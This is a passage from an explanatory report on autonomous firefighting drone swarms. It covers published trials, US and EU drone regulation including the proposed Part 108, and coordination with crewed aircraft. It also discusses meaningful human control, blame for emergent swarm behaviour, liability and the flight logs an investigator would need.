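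Producing the data he wants will take a lot of fires. Suppose crews without drones already keep 90% of small fires from spreading, and drones would raise this to 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 435 fires with drones and 435 without. One mountain district is unlikely to have that many for years. Aspen could learn something sooner by recording when each fire was reported, when the first drone arrived, how large the fire was by then, and whether it flared up again later. If San Bernardino kept the same records, the two services could pool them.

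### Who decided what?

The systems divide decisions between people and machines quite differently.

| System | Machines | People decide | Machines decide | Type | Who reported the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornwall, 2024 | One large aircraft, three small drones | Fire crews supervise | Where to look, what is a fire, when to approach | Possibly a swarm | The project partners |
| Anduril, Alaska | Sensor towers and several drones | Whether to attempt another fire | What is a fire, which drone goes | Fleet | XPRIZE and Mouallem |
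| Dryad, Alaska | 170 ground sensors, an observation drone, a suppression drone | Nothing during the response, by the company's account | Everything from alert to drop | Fleet | XPRIZE and Dryad |
| AURA Foresight, Alaska | Fixed sensors and rented drones | Nothing during detection | What is a fire | Unclear | XPRIZE and the team |
| Seneca, California | Five drones in a full system | Target, areas to avoid, further runs | Flight, aim and release | Fleet | The company, its customers and journalists |

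Anduril's drones get their tasks from central software. Dryad's machines act in a fixed order, with a sensor activating one drone and that drone's findings guiding the next. AURA Foresight calls its flying robots a swarm, but it also describes a platform that sends them out, and the award was for detection, not coordination. Nobody has yet published a test at a real fire in which twenty or more drones, each following local rules, decided among themselves where to go.

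This is partly good news for a fire service, because a fleet's movements are easier to explain than a swarm's. But these trials provide hardly any evidence on the difficulties particular to swarms, such as too many drones responding to one call or only some of them receiving a stop order.

Firefighting projects outside the laboratory offer little evidence on overrides of any kind. The Cornwall partners mention supervision but not how a supervisor could have called off an aircraft. Dryad advertises its drones as working with "no human operator in the loop", which leaves open whether somebody could have stepped in. Seneca's pilot can presumably call the drones back, and there is some time to do so because they attack one after another. If the five drones arrived 30 seconds apart, an operator who saw the first one miss would have two minutes before the last one dropped its load. The published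 accounts of Seneca's system describe no test of calling the drones back, and no flight in which one pilot supervised all five. Only one drone flew at each of the San Bernardino demonstration and the practice session that KJZZ visited.

The Alaska contest asked for full autonomy, so teams had no reason to include a step where a person approves the drop, although many firefighters prefer to confirm such actions themselves. An approval step could still fit within the ten-minute limit. A suppression drone flying at 30 miles an hour takes six minutes to travel 3 miles. If a tower or an observation drone has already taken a picture of the fire, an operator can spend two of those minutes checking it without delaying the drop.

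The check would be for cases where the software mistakes a decoy, such as a campfire, for a wildfire. A campfire usually has people beside it, and Dryad's drone can carry up to 100 litres of suppressant, so someone needs to notice the mistake before the drone releases its load.

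## Who is in charge, and who answers for what the swarm does?

Anyone who notices that a drone is about to drop its load on a campfire also needs the authority to stop it. In US law, that authority belongs to the remote pilot in command. eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the federal regulation on civil drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg) with their load, makes the pilot directly responsible for the flight and gives them final authority over it. The pilot must be able to direct the drone well enough to keep it within the rules, and must make sure it will not unduly endanger people if it goes out of control. An incident commander can decide what the drones are needed for, but the pilot can refuse a flight that would break those rules.

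### One person, one drone

Under Part 107, a person may not pilot more than one drone at a time, or act as visual observer (a helper who keeps the drone in sight) for more than one. The twenty drones on the moor would therefore need at least twenty people. Someone must be able to see each drone with the naked eye throughout the flight, and visibility from the control station must be at least 3 miles (4.8 km). Smoke on the moor would often reduce visibility below that.

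The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive many of these limits if the applicant shows that the flight would be safe, but Part 107 does not allow it to waive every rule.

| Rule | Can the FAA waive it? |
|---|---|
| One drone per pilot or observer | Yes |
| Keep the drone in sight | Yes, except to carry other people's property for pay |
| Stay below 400 feet (122 m), with good visibility | Yes |
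| Do not fly over people who are not taking part | Yes |
| Give way to other aircraft | Yes |
| Do not fly close enough to another aircraft to risk a collision | No |
| The pilot has final authority and can direct the drone | No |
| Do not drop objects in a way that creates an undue hazard | No |

A fire service could thus get permission for one person to fly twenty drones out of sight, but that person would still have to be able to direct them. This requirement is hard to meet in a swarm, where a drone behind a ridge may miss a stop order. The regulation does not state whether an order passed from drone to drone meets the requirement, or how late it may arrive. The pilot must also check before take-off that all the control links work, but this is little help if the drones lose contact later.

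Part 107 covers few of the drones that put out fires. Its limit for the whole aircraft is 55 pounds, and the load of one Seneca drone alone weighs nearly twice that. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) notes that heavier drones, such as some used in farming, can fly under a separate law. A government fire service can also fly its drones as public aircraft, with its own authorisation from the FAA.

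The European Union's 2019 drone regulation, which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, sets rules according to the risk of the flight. In the "open" category, which needs no prior permission, a drone generally has to stay in sight and must not drop anything. A drone that drops foam therefore belongs in a stricter category, where whoever runs the flight normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, granted in the UK by the Civil Aviation Authority. EU law also leaves firefighting on behalf of public authorities to the member states, so the rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency helps to write do not automatically bind a public brigade. Brigades on either side of a border may need separate permissions for the same swarm.

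### The American proposal for flights out of sight

Waivers suit occasional flights better than a service that has to respond to any fire in its district. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a regulation, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The proposal would permit public safety flights and allow some aircraft to weigh up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg), according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

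For larger or riskier operations, the proposal replaces the pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and staff training, while flight coordinators, who are in effect humans on the loop, watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither needs a pilot's certificate. The FAA's reason, quoted by DroneXL, is that the pilot's role changes as drones fly more of the mission themselves.

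The FAA would judge flights with several drones case by case. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), the main condition is that an organisation may not give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. The limit will usually be the number the coordinator can manage in an emergency. For example, if a helicopter is four minutes away and the coordinator needs 30 seconds to move each drone manually, they can clear at most eight. If a single order clears them all, the limit depends on how many drones fail to respond.

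Other parts of the proposal fit wildfires badly. An organisation would have to launch its drones from sites that it had designated in advance and controlled access to, and the FAA would have to approve the area of operation. A fire service that tows its launch platform towards each fire, as Seneca's customers can, might need approval for its whole district and have to designate a long list of lay-bys and fields as launch sites.

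None of this was in force at the start of December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final version had been under White House review since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December. A Transportation Department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* expected the final version to be close to the published proposal.

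### When a helicopter arrives

The FAA keeps most small drones below 400 feet to keep them away from crewed aircraft. This separation fails at a wildfire because helicopters and aeroplanes also descend below 400 feet to drop water or scoop it from a lake. Their pilots fly low through smoke and have little chance of spotting a small drone.

On 9 January 2025, a privately flown drone hit a Canadian water-scooping aeroplane that was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and made a hole in its left wing. The crew landed safely, but the aircraft was out of service for several days while the fires were still burning. According to the US Justice Department, the man flying the drone had sent it more than 2 km towards the fire and lost sight of it. He later pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of a drone. The collision shows that a single small drone in the wrong place can take a firefighting aircraft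 out of action, but it is not evidence of how swarms behave, because it involved one hobbyist with one drone.

Regulators try to prevent such collisions by closing the airspace. The FAA can declare a temporary flight restriction around a fire, and Part 107 requires drone pilots to obey it. If the restriction is meant to protect relief aircraft, an aircraft taking part in the response may enter under the direction of the official in charge at the scene. The incident commander would therefore direct where a fire service's swarm flies as well as what it does.

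On larger US wildfires, an aerial supervisor coordinates the aircraft. Arriving crews call in at 12 nautical miles from the fire and hold at 7 if they get no reply. A helicopter at 100 knots covers those last 7 miles in 4.2 minutes. In that time, a drone at 15 m/s can fly about 3.8 km, minus the distance it could have covered while the order was reaching it.

Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft and may not pass over, under or ahead of it "unless well clear", a phrase with no distance attached. Small drones may not normally transmit on ADS-B, the radio system by which many aircraft broadcast their position. The helicopter's own display is therefore unlikely to show the drones, and its pilot depends on what the swarm's operator reports. A workable procedure might go like this:

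1. The aerial supervisor tells the operator which valley the helicopter will use and when.
2. The operator orders the drones to leave by a route that does not cross the helicopter's path, and stops further launches.
3. Each drone confirms when it has landed or reached its holding area.
4. The operator reports how many are clear, and where the others last were.
5. The supervisor decides whether the helicopter may enter. The drones stay away until the supervisor releases them.

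The fourth step is the most likely to go wrong. The pilot needs to know that every drone has left, so "the drones are leaving" is no use if nineteen have gone and one is still circling behind a ridge.

#### Who gives way to whom?

According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*, the proposed Part 108 would reverse the usual order by giving drones right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. Drones would have to yield to crewed aircraft that are broadcasting their position or are taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. They would also have to yield in busy controlled airspace (classes B and C) and over the most densely populated areas.

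AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, objects that this moves much of the burden of avoiding collisions onto crewed aircraft. The FAA reopened the question for comment in January 2026. According to AVweb, a later report by the GAO, the congressional watchdog, found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

Most firefighting helicopters would presumably broadcast their position and so keep priority, but a ridge can block that signal just as it blocks the drones' radios. Without the signal, nothing prompts a drone to move. A fire service can avoid this problem by having its drones clear the area for any crewed aircraft, whatever the law ends up allowing.

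### Meaningful human control

Aviation rules name a responsible person, but they do not guarantee that this person controls what happens. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018, in a paper on autonomous systems. Verhagen applies both to firefighting robots:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
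- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

Suppose a fire service bans drops within 30 m of people. Flames are burning 35 m from a ground crew, and the operator approves an attack by two drones. Each drone keeps 10 m from its neighbours and releases its foam as near to the target as it can get. The first hovers over the flames. The second arrives while the first is still there, so it moves 10 m towards the crew and drops its foam 25 m from them.

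The swarm fails the tracking condition. The crew's safety was a reason for the 30 m limit, but it did not influence the rule that moved the second drone. The designer could fix this by having each drone recheck the crew's position just before release.

A fixed limit can also keep drones away when the crew needs them close. If flames cut off the crew's way out, they may want foam right beside them, and drones that always stay 30 m away would not be responding to the most important reason. The crew or the commander needs a way to lift the limit. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons come first if the commander wants to save the road and the crew leader wants the drones to stay away.

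The tracing condition is also not met, although a person approved the attack. The operator knew why foam should not fall near a crew but not that drones move aside for each other. The developer knew about this spacing rule but not about the crew. The condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, so their combined knowledge does not meet it.

Training could fix this. With three drones in a row, the last may end up 20 m from the target, so an operator who knows the rule would approve a three-drone attack only on flames at least 50 m from people. The operator needs to know how far the group can stray from what they approved, but doesn't need to predict every movement.

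#### Can a fire service measure it?

Verhagen asked five experts how to measure meaningful human control over a firefighting robot. Their discussion led to a method that combines simulations with interviews. One part of the method examines decisions the robot makes itself and classifies the person's responses the way engineers classify an alarm's outputs.

In a hypothetical season, the drones treat 200 drops as routine, but investigators later find that people were dangerously close in ten of them. The operators stepped in on seven of those ten (hits, 70%) and let three go ahead (misses). They also stopped 19 of the 190 harmless drops (false alarms, 10%). Verhagen suggests that false alarms matter less for human control, which is fair, but each one also delays the response to a growing fire.

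The experts thought measuring outcomes was not enough. An operator might stop a dangerous drop because of a low-battery warning. This counts as a hit even though the operator didn't understand the danger, so Verhagen would also interview operators about their reasons.

Operators can feel responsible without understanding what the swarm is doing. Verhagen found that people took on more moral responsibility when a simulated robot explained the possible consequences of a decision. That is probably good for an attentive operator, but an operator may also feel responsible for a drop that no warning on the display could have helped them prevent.

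### Can a supervisor be blamed for emergent behaviour?

The argument for blaming the operator is that they accepted the job and launched the drones, knowing the drones could behave unexpectedly and having the authority to keep them on the ground. Robots cannot answer for what they do, so if no person does, neither the injured firefighter nor the public gets an account of what happened.

Critics reply that blame requires a fair chance to do otherwise. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn may act in ways neither maker nor user can predict, so nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. He called this a "responsibility gap". The moor drones do not learn, but their group behaviour can be just as hard to predict. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that the person nearest the machine will be blamed for a system over which they had little control.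 She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Both worries apply to the second drone. If its foam hit a firefighter, investigators would find the operator's approval in the log and might look no further. Yet the operator may have had only two or three seconds between the drone's sidestep and the release.

Designers can often predict how frequently a swarm will fail, even when nobody can predict a particular failure. On the moor, no operator could tell which fire would get no helpers, but the designer could calculate that about one in 22 would get none. A service that accepts this rate has made a decision, and it would be unfair to blame the operator who happens to be on duty when one of those fires spreads. It is fairer to blame the operator if training had covered the failure, the display showed it, and there was time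 to act.

Careful testing would still miss some behaviour. Verhagen lists four kinds of responsibility gap, which concern culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). Even if nobody deserves punishment, a fire service can explain the accident, compensate the victim and change the rule.

### Dividing the duties

The FAA's proposal points towards such a division, because it moves responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation, as Nilsson explains. Under Part 107, according to the trade publication DRONELIFE, even a waiver for a whole company had to be in one person's name. The table applies the proposed duties to the foam drop. (In the FAA's documents, "operator" means the organisation.)

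| Who | Duties in the proposal | What this could mean for the foam drop |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Test the aircraft against agreed standards, set its operating limits, keep safety data | Find out how far drones move aside for each other, and tell customers |
| Fire service | Train staff, follow the limits, assign no more drones than a person can manage | Adopt the 50 m rule and practise it |
| Person directing the drones | Oversee the flight and intervene if necessary | Check where the crew is and stop a drop that breaks the rule |

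If the maker never tested several drones at one target, it bears most of the fault. If it did test this, but the service kept its 30 m rule anyway, the service is to blame. The operator is at fault if they were trained in the 50 m rule and knowingly approved a three-drone attack at 35 m, but not if the display showed the crew's position from half a minute earlier. The proposal's standards cover individual aircraft, but the sidestep arises between aircraft that each work properly, so someone would have to write a standard for the group.

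Courts and insurers, rather than regulators, decide who pays an injured firefighter. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. That could matter a great deal for a swarm, which can fail without any single line of code being wrong. A court may also presume a defect if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence, so makers would have their own reason to keep good logs.

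### What the log has to contain

Under the FAA's outline of Part 108, an organisation would record each flight's date, time, duration, purpose and path, the aircraft's registration number, and the names of the people assigned to it. It would also report events such as loss of control or communication, malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area, and damage over $500.

For the foam drop, these records would show that the second drone flew to a point near the crew and who was on duty. They would not show why it went there. An investigator would also need:

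- the version of the controller on each drone, with all its settings
- what each drone sensed, and the messages it received from its neighbours
- every order, with the sender's name and the time at which each drone received it
- the crew's position as the drones had it, and as the operator's screen showed it
- each approval, how long the operator had to decide, and whether they opened the video.

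The OFFSET log left out the third item, the sender. The clocks also have to agree. At 15 m/s, a one-second clock error misplaces a drone by 15 m, which is more than the 10 m sidestep the investigator is trying to explain.

Storage is a minor problem. If twenty drones each save 500 bytes of data ten times a second, they produce 360 MB an hour, excluding video. Recovering the data is harder, because if a drone burns, its log is lost too. Each drone could send a short summary to its neighbours every few seconds, so that they have a rough record of its last minutes.

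A fire service can use a practice flight to check its log before relying on it. Afterwards, someone who was not there could load the records into a simulator and try to reproduce what the drones did. If the second drone moved aside in the real flight but stays over the flames in the simulation, either the simulator is wrong or something is missing from the log.
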